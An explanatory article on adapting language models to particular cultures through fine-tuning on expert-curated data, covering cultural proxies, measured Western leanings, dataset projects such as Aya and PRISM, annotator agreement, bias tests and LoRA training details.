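# Fine-tuning language models for particular cultures with expert-curated data, and checking the results for bias

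## What it means to fine-tune a language model for a culture

Cultural adaptation means changing a language model so that its answers suit a particular population's knowledge, norms, values and ways of speaking. Developers often do this by fine-tuning an existing conversational model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Ideally, people with recognised knowledge of the culture write, select or correct these examples.

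Many everyday requests have no single good answer across cultures. For example, a second-year student might ask a chatbot what to do about a degree that they hate and are failing. Their parents chose the degree, spent their savings and borrowed money to pay for it, and warn that leaving would humiliate the family in the community. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put this dilemma and nine similar ones to three commercial models. An adviser who puts the individual first might help the student plan how to leave and how to talk frankly with their parents. Elsewhere, the frank talk could be poor advice. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) presents a safety test for chatbots that children use. Under its grading rules for China, an answer loses marks if it coaches a child to defy or directly confront parents, and answers that save face do better.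 These rules describe common expectations and don't fit everyone, so some Chinese students would still want the frank talk.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

A conversational model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the words that follow a text. Developers first adjust the weights by having the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it English. They then train the model on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. The base model is the model before any cultural adaptation.

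Fine-tuning resumes that training on a smaller set. For each example, the training procedure compares the model's predictions with the desired answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. Some methods, such as LoRA, keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. The change applies in every conversation, whether or not users mention where they come from. Training a model from scratch costs more. Researchers at IIT Bombay and other Indian institutions did this for Param 1, a model with 2.9 billion weights, and drew a quarter of its training data from Indic languages, according to Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture*.

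Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. A user or developer adds text to the request, such as an instruction to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan, and the effect lasts only as long as that text stays in the conversation. This takes few resources, and anyone can do it. However, the model can draw only on what it learned in training and what the prompt supplies, and whoever writes the prompt has to know which country to name.

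### What stands in for culture

Researchers can't train a model on a culture or measure one directly, so they use proxies. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a 2025 survey of 127 publications by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, groups what these proxies have to cover into three branches. The branches are ideational (concepts, knowledge, values, norms and morals, artifacts such as poetry), linguistic (dialects, styles, registers, genres) and social (the relationship between speakers, the setting, the purpose of the exchange, demographics). Most of the work surveyed uses standard languages or national borders as proxies, which leaves the linguistic and social branches little studied.

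Country is the most convenient substitute for culture because surveys report results by country. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) defends this choice because some value patterns broadly characterise national populations, but grants that national data fit diverse and polarised countries badly. Even small things vary within a country. Liu and colleagues note that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday cultural knowledge across 16 countries and regions, with questions such as which snack preschool children commonly eat. It collected five local answers to each question, and on average the most popular answer drew only 3.16 of the five votes.

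A request's language is easy to detect, but countries with different cultures can share a language. GPT-4's scores on BLEnD differed by 31.63 percentage points between questions about South Korea and questions about North Korea, though both sets were in Korean. Changing a prompt's language does change a model's answers, but the changes don't appear to follow known cultural divisions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) grouped languages by how they shift models' answers on political topics and compared the groups with a well-known division of the world into civilisations. Across 330 ways of running the comparison, the median agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

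Social norms are more concrete. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests them with about 2,600 short stories that reflect etiquette in 75 countries; the model has to judge whether a character behaved acceptably. In one story, a dinner guest finishes everything on his plate to show his enjoyment, which breaks an Egyptian custom of leaving a little food as a sign of appreciation. Rules of etiquette can be checked, but they leave out the reasons behind a custom and the occasions when people ignore it. NormAd also takes its norms from a resource written for outsiders. Australian organisations created it to teach Australians about other cultures, though its compilers did interview members of the communities concerned.

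The last common substitute is survey answers, especially those from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs that has run in waves since the 1980s and now reaches representative samples in about 120 countries and territories. It usefully records what ordinary people report about themselves, but it misses whatever its closed questions don't cover, and national averages hide disagreement. Researchers often compress ten of its questions into a two-dimensional "cultural map". One axis runs from survival values to self-expression values (such as tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality), and the other runs from traditional to secular values. According to *GYROval* (2026), these axes order societies in a contestable way, and the index behind them does not measure quite the same thing in every cultural zone.

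All four substitutes share a weakness when the aim is good advice. Liu and colleagues borrow a distinction from public health between surface adaptation, which supplies familiar language and concepts, and deep adaptation, which would let a model act as a member of the culture would, even when no one asks about the culture directly. The student's request calls for deep adaptation because it never mentions culture. A model also has to recognise when culture matters. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) counts this as part of cultural awareness, and gives mathematical reasoning as a task where culture does not matter and hate-speech detection as one where it does.

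### The cultural default

Adapting a model to a culture takes more than adding local detail, because the model's answers already sit closer to some cultures than to others. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early measurement of this. Its revised version covers five GPT models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024. Tao and colleagues asked each model the ten survey questions, placed its answers on the cultural map and measured their distance from 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

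Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models declined to answer too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, four of them Chinese, all fell in the self-expression half. Their precise positions are much less certain. Switching the prompt from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved a model by as much as 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs, random variation and sensitivity to wording together exceeded the spread between models. This is a good reason to distrust any ranking of models by culture. It weakens the finding of a shared lean less, because models that lean the same way will naturally differ little from one another.

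A model does not necessarily reflect the values of the country where it was built, either. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models, two of them Chinese, and none aligned strongly with China. However, *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study with a different questionnaire in which GPT-4's answers fitted Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

Questionnaires differ from requests for advice, so Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas are a useful test. The study covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as they stood in early 2026, with users from ten countries. Two other language models graded each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Answers to requests in English with no country named averaged 4.23. When the user wrote in the local language and named the country, the average was 4.15 for Germany, 3.77 for Nigeria,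 3.50 for China and 2.93 for India. The models do adjust to the user's country and language, but their average answers mostly stay on the individualist side of the scale.

Jeripity Venkata goes further and reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the values of the users' own countries, with Japan as the one exception, where the advice was more group-minded than the survey answers. The study compared a grade for the advice with a survey average rescaled to run from 1 to 5. The rescaled averages put China at exactly 1.00 on respect for authority and Japan at exactly 5.00 on divorce. A national average can reach the end of the original scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, so the rescaling probably stretched the differences between countries. The other studies found a lean in the same direction, but its size and the Japanese exception may not hold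 up under a better measure.

### How far prompting corrects it

Naming a country in the prompt brings a model closer to that country's culture on average, but sometimes moves it further away. Tao and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to answer as a person from the country cut its mean distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) found a similar average gain in five openly available models, whose mean distances fell from between 2.2 and 3.2 to between 1.0 and 2.0. An automatic search for better prompt wording reduced the distance further for four of the five.

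The form of the prompt also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compared four models' answers to 101 survey questions with those of real respondents, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.343 when the prompt didn't mention a country and 0.336 when it stated where the user was from. The gap fell to 0.313 when the prompt asked the model to play a person from that country, and to 0.270 when it asked the model to predict how such a person would answer. The order was the same for two of the other models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference between the three ways of naming a country.

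At least some models, then, seem to hold more information about a population's views than they use when a member of that population asks for help. The practical case for changing the weights is that real users are usually in the weakest of these conditions, or in none of them, since few people state their nationality before asking about their parents.

### An early case of fine-tuning for values

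In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) showed that such a change can take very little data. Working at OpenAI, they chose eight sensitive topics, wrote down a position on each, and hired a professional writer to answer questions according to those positions. The dataset had 80 questions, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted topics on which the model had done badly.

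The fine-tuned models were versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion weights. Human raters, who did not know which model had produced a text, judged the fine-tuned models' answers closer to the written positions, and automatic scores for toxic language fell. Both effects were strongest in the largest model. A control model, fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, scored between the base and fine-tuned models on toxicity, so good prose explains only part of the reduction. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set. The largest model stayed within one percentage point of its base model on most tests of general ability.

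The positions followed American and international human rights law, which Solaiman and Dennison describe as one cultural lens. They also suspect that the 80 answers worked by drawing out what GPT-3 had already learned, in which case the method may struggle with cultures that the original training text barely covers. Adaptation matters most for these cultures. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) adds that the process takes a lot of labour and that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators all influence it.

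### Three meanings of bias

Researchers use "bias" for at least three faults. A model may produce stereotyped content, applying a generalisation about a group to a person without evidence. It may misrepresent a group's views, as when it is asked to answer as Jordanians would and its answers resemble those of Finns. Or it may give a group less accurate or less useful answers than other people get. In BLEnD's 2024 tests, for example, models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

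The usual test for stereotyped content is *BBQ* (2021), a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while the grandson asks for one at the front, and the model must pick which of them was hearing impaired. One option is always that there isn't enough information. BBQ asks each question with and without the fact that settles it, and this option is correct only when the fact is missing. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that BBQ's nine categories are those relevant to the United States. A good score therefore gives little assurance about caste bias, for example.

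Reducing one of these faults can worsen another. Wedgwood and colleagues cite an earlier finding that prompts naming a country can draw out stereotyped justifications, even though they can also move answers towards the survey averages. One stereotype can also replace another. In PALMS, the word that the largest base model most often attached to Muslims referred to Islamism; after fine-tuning it was "Heterosexual". For Jews, the model's top words changed from derogatory ones to "Intelligence", which is kinder but still a generalisation.

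A model can also avoid stereotypes by being too cautious to be useful. If fine-tuning taught a model to choose "not enough information" for every BBQ question, the model would never give a stereotyped answer, but it would fail every question that supplied the fact needed to answer it. For this reason, *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) reports usefulness separately from bias. Further training can make a model lose abilities it had before. A model that became more polite to Amharic speakers but lost some medical knowledge would not clearly serve them better. Developers can check for losses in general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test in the style of school exams and textbooks.

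## How expert-curated cultural data are made

A cultural fine-tuning dataset usually pairs prompts that a user might type with the answers that the model should learn to give. Some datasets instead contain people's ratings of several answers to the same prompt. Developers can pay experts to write this material, ask experts to correct a model's drafts, collect it from volunteers and online communities, or have a model generate it from local documents.

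### From brief to finished record

Over a year, volunteers produced the Aya dataset's 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Dataset*). Cohere For AI, the research lab of the company Cohere, coordinated the work. In one pair, the prompt is a question in Igbo about how the Igbo celebrate the new yam festival. The answer describes a celebration at the end of the farming season that opens with thanksgiving and continues with feasting, music and the sharing of new yams.

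A record begins with a brief, and Aya's let volunteers choose their own topics. It asked for examples that represented their language, culture, literature, history and region. Telugu speakers used this freedom to add as many poems as they could find in the Sathakam, a traditional form that Indian schools teach. In PALMS, by contrast, the developers set the topics and positions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave participants some direction when they collected people's ratings of chatbot answers. They asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something that people in their community disagree on. The open conversations tended to be about recipes, travel and popular culture, while the second kind covered relationships, job searches and religion. A completely open brief would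 therefore probably yield few requests like the one from the student whose parents chose the degree.

The next step is to find contributors. Anyone fluent in a language could join Aya, and volunteers gave their country, languages, dialects, gender and age range when they registered. Even the login method affected who joined. The website at first required an account with Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries, so the organisers added Google login.

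A volunteer then wrote the prompt and the answer. Not everyone understood the format, and one person supplied 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic that used an extract from a text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. Writers also had to make choices that depended on the language. A French answer about a teacher has to use the masculine form, the feminine or both, and Japanese and Yoruba speakers choose words according to the status of the person they address. The organisers left these choices to the writers and told those in doubt to imagine the voice they would expect a language model to have.

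A second volunteer could edit the pair, and a third could rate the edit. Edited answers were 25% longer on average. The guidelines encouraged full sentences and paragraphs, and a public leaderboard showed how highly other volunteers rated each person's work. Longer entries tended to get better ratings (correlation 0.27). This kind of review can make answers more complete, but training on them may also make a model wordy. Singh and colleagues do not guarantee that somebody checked every entry.

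Projects need a rule for when contributors disagree. Aya released both the original and the edited version if the edits changed at least five characters. For a separate set of test prompts, a third reviewer decided when the first two disagreed. PRISM keeps every rating and links it to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it, so later users can see whether disagreement varies with age, religion or region. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the dataset for experiments on personalised fine-tuning because few other datasets link ratings to profiles.

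Each pair in Aya has a language label, and a dialect label if the volunteer supplied one, though only 6.6% of registered users named a dialect. A data card describes the whole collection. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* that developers also publish figures on the regions and demographics of the people who did the work. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether one person or eighty people wrote the pairs in a language.

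### Four sources and their errors

Pawar and colleagues call handmade datasets the gold standard for quality, but say that time and money make large ones hard to produce. *Aya Model* (2024) also describes human-written instruction data as far more expensive to collect than other kinds. PALMS showed that a small dataset can be enough for some purposes. The most likely errors in handmade data are omissions. Experts write about what they know, in language they consider correct, and there is no second version to compare with theirs to find what they left out.

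Experts can produce more examples by correcting a model's drafts than by writing their own. For CIDAR, an Arabic dataset, ChatGPT translated a set of English instructions, and native speakers then adapted the content to the local culture and checked the language. The drawback is that the experts don't choose the questions. The Aya team met this problem when it prepared English prompts for a multilingual test. A translation program turned a question about the bleak, a kind of fish, into a Spanish question about feeling discouraged. A human translator can fix that kind of error, but the team dropped a prompt asking why NFL football is called football when players mainly use their hands, because even a perfect translation would still be a question about American sport.

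Volunteers cost little in wages, but the number of contributions varies widely between languages. Aya received 14,597 entries in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers withdrew when civil war broke out. Singh and colleagues also warn that relying on a few frequent contributors can narrow the content. French entries, for example, might include a lot about the food and history of France and very little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

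PRISM paid its 1,500 participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or roughly £16,000 in total before fees and staff time. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider, which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The ratings record preferences but add no local knowledge, because participants could choose only among the models' answers, even when all of them missed a local custom.

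CultureBank collects people's descriptions of cultural practices without recruiting anyone. Its developers had a language model extract them from social media, according to Pawar and colleagues. This is cheap and captures what people say unprompted, but the developers can't easily tell whether someone who describes a custom belongs to the culture, visited it once or is repeating a cliché.

Synthetic text costs the least per example. Pawar and colleagues describe CRAFT, a method that uses cultural keywords to pick passages from a large body of text and has a model write questions about them. Other methods start from Wikipedia or survey answers. The model may misread a passage, and any slant in the source carries over to every example built on it. For many African languages, most of the text easily found online comes from news sites, so the examples will tend to sound like news reports.

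Local documents can also reflect government policy. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes FarmerChat, a chatbot that advises farmers in India and three African countries. In Andhra Pradesh it draws only on the state government's documents, because the government favours natural farming and does not want to promote chemicals. That rule is reasonable for a service that works alongside the state, but a training set generated from the same documents would present the policy as the local way of farming. Synthetic text is best suited to facts already recorded in reliable documents, which do not include most of what the student with the unwanted degree needs.

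### What the labour involves

Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied eight non-profit systems in farming, health, education and law that together served seven countries and 18 languages. They interviewed ten developers and seven domain experts, but no users. Two of the four researchers had helped to build three of the systems, though they did not take part in the interviews. Developers trained or fine-tuned a model for five of the systems. The other three relied on prompts and on documents that the system looked up.

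One FarmerChat developer estimated that collecting and preparing data takes about 80% of the effort in fine-tuning. The ReadAI team, whose tool assesses how well children read aloud, gathered about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children. About 2,900 volunteers spent 475 hours labelling 33,000 samples. The team first recorded with noise-cancelling microphones, but the model did badly in the noisy places where assessments happen, so they had to collect speech again. For PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Africa, people labelled about 100,000 messages by hand so that a small model could learn to spot emergencies.

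Reviewing AI drafts also takes a lot of work. Shiksha Copilot produces lesson plans for Indian teachers. GPT-4 wrote the plans in English, because its teaching content was weaker in Kannada, and an Indian model translated them. When asked for everyday dishes that contain vitamins, the system often gave examples like Caesar salad, which children in rural India don't know. One group of teachers corrected the language and matched the plans to the curriculum, and classroom teachers then adapted them to their pupils. The review covered roughly 800 plans per grade in six grades, or about 4,800 for each state, and teachers have to repeat it whenever the curriculum changes. These plans were for classrooms, but correcting AI drafts for a training set involves the same kind of work.

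How much local variation a project could handle depended on its funding. VetBot, which answers questions about livestock, did not recognise several dialect words that farmers in Tamil Nadu used for "fever". Its developers added these words to the prompt until there were too many, and then asked farmers to use standard Tamil. The FarmerChat project had more resources and built a glossary that mapped Bhojpuri words to Hindi.

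The teams checked for accuracy and obvious danger, but not for subtler harms such as cultural, caste and identity bias, because they lacked the time and resources. Expert involvement therefore doesn't guarantee a check for bias, and projects have to plan and fund one separately.

### Who counts as an expert

The case for professional knowledge is strongest where a mistake can injure someone. Doctors reviewed every message from CataractBot, which supports eye-surgery patients in India. Experts who checked VetBot found that it returned treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs, because the Tamil word for goat is *aadu* and the word for lamb is *semmari aadu*. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers, instead relied on people with less training, sending difficult questions to local people who had relevant knowledge but were not doctors. Because any one of them might have gaps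 in their knowledge, a language model combined several replies into one answer. The replies often came too late to help the patient.

Lived experience matters most where nobody has written the knowledge down. For BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge, Myung and colleagues recruited ordinary people from each place, and they had to approach North Koreans directly. Some Aya volunteers wrote entries with their grandparents. Others argued with the coordinators about which dialects should count as languages. Professionals can also miss how people talk. Among FarmerChat users, women often described farm machinery in non-technical words, men used more technical terms, and older farmers kept to traditional vocabulary.

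Mihalcea and colleagues invent an example of the outsider's error. An 11-year-old Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models, and it suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because he played a significant part in the country's history. Every fact in the justification could be correct, but a Romanian would see at once that the recommendation is wrong. Mihalcea and colleagues suggest working closely with cultural experts or anthropologists who have an insider's view.

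It is sensible to judge expertise by what a person can check. A clinician can judge whether advice about a fever is safe, and a linguist can identify a sentence's dialect and level of politeness. An elder may remember how families used to hold a ceremony, while a younger member of the community knows whether they still do. For the student who wants to leave a degree, a psychologist could recognise signs of danger, and people who have defied their parents, or decided not to, could describe what followed. None of them is qualified to decide what the student ought to do, so a dataset that records only one expert's answer presents a personal judgement as a cultural rule.

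### When a narrow panel speaks for everyone

PRISM includes an experiment on how a panel's size and membership affect which model it chooses. Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people each in the United States and Britain to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. They drew random panels from these samples, identified the model each panel rated highest, and measured how well that model suited various groups. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size.

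Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that appeared to suit the population as a whole better than those chosen by mixed panels, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white panel. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of giving an American participant's favourite of the answers on offer. The panels chose between finished models and did not write training data, but curators make a similar choice each time they approve one answer over another.

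Panels for cultural data often draw on a narrow range of people. About 68% of Aya's registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. An urban, educated panel could easily describe a wedding or a family dispute as its own class knows it, and the record would still be labelled as representing the whole country. Regions can also be left out. Aya has many Malay entries but none in the dialects that are common in some Malaysian states.

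Developers can counter this with quotas. Shiksha Copilot's experts divided Karnataka into northern, southern and coastal regions, and the system let teachers choose among examples from several of them. In Uttar Pradesh, ReadAI's developers selected ten districts that together covered as many mother tongues as possible, and they recorded both boys and girls. Regional quotas are fairly easy because people's addresses are known. Recruiting by class and caste is harder, and a regional quota doesn't balance either.

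### How much culture ordinary training data contain

Because curation is slow, a developer might hope to find enough cultural examples in existing datasets. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, looked for such examples by having a language model label 5.6 million texts and prompts from ten datasets. One label recorded whether an item involved culture and, if so, whether as knowledge, preferences, social interaction, bias or a more general reference. The table gives the share of items with any cultural label in seven of the datasets.

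| Dataset | Use | Share with a cultural label |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web text | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions and answers | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences between answers | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instructions from volunteers | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preferences from a varied panel | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

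The later stages of training contain much less cultural material than the first. In Sahu and colleagues' figures, the cultural share rises between instruction data and preference data, although they describe a consistent decline from stage to stage. The rise is probably due to subject matter, since mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction sample and only 4% of the preference sample. Within the humanities and arts, the cultural share falls from 49% to 36%.

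The method may exaggerate the first drop. The model processed whole documents in the pretraining sample but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. Small languages also made up a far larger share of the pretraining sample than of the full collection. But neither difference is likely to explain a fall from 65% to under 1%. Real conversations had about twice the cultural share of the instruction data, which suggests that developers train models on less cultural material than people bring to them.

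Including more languages increased the number of countries covered but did not raise the cultural share much. Coverage within a language was also uneven. Of the Portuguese web texts with a cultural label and an identifiable place, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. In the ordinary training datasets and the chatbot conversations combined, only 3% of medical and health questions had a cultural label. Sahu and colleagues also asked 81 people where they most wanted better cultural awareness, and the top answers were creative writing, translation and messages. The survey is weak evidence about users worldwide, because 44 of the 76 people who named a region lived in the United States or Canada.

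### What low agreement means for "expert consensus"

To check the labels, Sahu and colleagues gave 100 Aya prompts to paid annotators, with three native speakers for each language. All had at least a bachelor's degree. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators would differ on 80% of items by chance but actually differ on 56%, alpha is 1 − 0.56/0.80, or 0.30. On the culture labels, alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, and five of the seven language groups scored below 0.35. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below about 0.67. The same annotators agreed much better on whether a prompt referred to a place, with values from 0.47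 to 0.94.

Part of the disagreement arises because the annotators had to pick exactly one category and the categories overlap. A question about a wedding gift in Egypt, for example, involves both knowledge and social interaction. The low agreement values show that educated native speakers with the same instructions often can't agree on how to categorize a cultural question, but they don't show that the annotators held different views of their culture or would disagree about a good answer.

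A majority vote among three such people still produces a single label for most prompts, so the finished dataset looks unanimous, even though three other annotators might well have produced different labels. A claim that data reflect "expert consensus" therefore means little unless the developers report how often the experts agreed before anyone voted, discussed or edited. Keeping the individual judgements, as PRISM does, lets others see whether the minority view was a mistake or the settled opinion of a particular group.

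### Filtering is a weak substitute for curation

Sahu and colleagues then tested two ways of using their labels in training. For the data, they translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci Instruct into 66 other languages to make 3.1 million examples.

In the first test, Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that already followed instructions, using only the 15% of examples that had a cultural label. In the second, they used Tiny Aya Base, an earlier version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained it on all the examples, once unchanged and once with labels for culture, subject, task, place and language inserted between the prompt and the answer. They hid some of the labels at random so that the model would learn to infer them.

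| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Change after filtered cultural data | Tiny Aya Base, trained on all data | Change when labels were added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday knowledge) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

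The tests don't show that labels are 7.8 points better than filtering on NormAd, because they started from different models and made different comparisons. The weaker model had more room to improve. The first test compared a finished model before and after extra training, while the second compared versions of a model trained with and without labels. Even with labels, the second model scored only 47.3 on BBQ, far below the 67.0 that Tiny Aya Global started with.

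Both headline results for NormAd also depend on the prompts. They come from prompts in many languages, without instructions to reason step by step. When the prompts included those instructions, the labels lowered the score from 68.6 to 64.7. With English prompts and no reasoning, filtered data raised Tiny Aya Global's score by 3.4 points instead of 0.2. Each figure comes from a single run, and the cultural labels may account for only part of the gains because the labels covered much more than culture.

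Filtering still has weaknesses that better testing wouldn't fix. It can't add topics that the original data lack. Here the original prompts were in English, so the 474,800 remaining examples may amount to only about 7,000 different prompts, repeated across languages. The filter was also applied only to prompts, and nobody checked whether the answers suited the culture in question. Many of the prompts were barely cultural. Under the labelling rules, a request to translate a sentence about croissants into French counted as cultural, as did a sum about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees. A curator would notice missing topics, replace bad answers and remove prompts like these.

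The loss in mathematics may be ordinary forgetting after training on a narrow selection. But Sahu and colleagues did not train the same model on a random 15% of the data, so the dataset itself may have caused the loss. They call the filtering results disappointing compared with those of earlier studies that fine-tuned models on purpose-made cultural data, and suggest that curation may work better. They did not test that suggestion directly by training Tiny Aya on a hand-curated set of the same size.

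## How models are trained on cultural data

The training method depends largely on what kind of data the experts produce. Written answers suit supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce them. Pairs of better and worse answers suit preference training. Facts or norms suit reinforcement learning if a grader can check the model's answers against them. Developers also have to decide whether to use one model for every culture or a separate adapter for each.

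### Supervised fine-tuning

Take the Aya record that pairs an Igbo question about the new yam festival with a volunteer's answer. The training software cuts both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds them to the model in order. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is large when the model gave little probability to the tokens that the volunteer actually wrote:

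L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)]

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so most of the loss comes from tokens the model gave a low probability.

The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens. The model still reads the prompt, but training doesn't push it to write similar prompts. This is useful with cultural data because a prompt may contain a prejudice that the model should respond to, not imitate.

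The software then works out how the loss would change if each trainable weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with a given weight. The learning rate is usually tiny, between 0.00001 and 0.0002 in the supervised stages described below. The software repeats the weight update for batches of perhaps 16 or 32 examples until it has gone through the dataset once or several times.

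This loss does not reward a good answer that is worded differently from the one in the dataset. If the dataset has one answer to the student who wants to leave a degree, training makes that answer more probable and all others less probable, including advice that another expert would have preferred.

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early method that used survey answers instead of experts' writing. The team chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey and treated each population's average answer as correct. With GPT-4's help, they reworded each question ten times without changing the answer, which added 500 examples per culture. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on this data cost about $6 for each of nine cultures, which the team defined mainly by language. The Arabic model, for instance, was trained on the average of Jordanian and Iraqi answers. On 59 test sets,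 most of them for detecting offensive, hateful or otherwise objectionable text, the adapted models beat GPT-3.5 by an average of 8.1% in F1. This score is high only when a model flags most of the right items and few of the wrong ones.

Rewording a question adds variety to the training data but no knowledge, and it can change the question's meaning. One survey item is about whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life. Automatic synonym replacement changed this goal to "to bring vanity to my parents" but kept the original answer.

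Part of the gain may also be largely unrelated to culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the training method to Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion weights. In the version already trained to follow instructions, the share of unusable replies fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but average F1 fell from 30.0 to 28.0. In the version without instruction training, average F1 rose from 23.8 to 27.2. Training on survey questions evidently taught both versions to reply in the required format, which can raise a score without improving a model's knowledge of what a population finds offensive.

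### LoRA and the size of an adapter

Most of the studies in this section trained adapters and left the original weights alone. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Here r is the rank, and α is a fixed number that scales the change. Training adjusts only A and B. B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

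The full matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B together contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of that total. At rank 256, they contain 2,097,152, or 12.5%. A model has many such matrices, and the reduction applies to each one that gets an adapter, so developers can store dozens of adapters alongside a single copy of the base model.

The rank limits how complicated the change can be. At rank 16, every change to the matrix is a mixture of only 16 patterns. That may be enough to shift tone or draw out knowledge the model already has, but a large body of new facts, such as regional recipes, may need a higher rank, which takes more memory and makes it easier for the model to memorise its examples. Each pass over the data brings the model closer to the experts' answers, but after several passes it may repeat their sentences and lose other abilities. Developers can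 detect memorisation by setting some examples aside and checking whether the loss on them begins to rise while the loss on the training examples keeps falling.

The published choices of rank and number of training passes vary widely. Adilazuarda and colleagues used rank 64 and six passes for every culture. Hosseinbeigi, Seif Kashani and colleagues (2025) adapted models to Persian in the *Matina* project. They used rank 32 and one pass for 340,000 translation examples, but rank 256 and six passes for 56,074 tourism examples. They tried many configurations, tested each new version on 20 to 30 prompts and had people compare the acceptable ones with earlier versions. Neither group published a comparison that varied only the rank or only the number of passes, so their settings are starting points at best.

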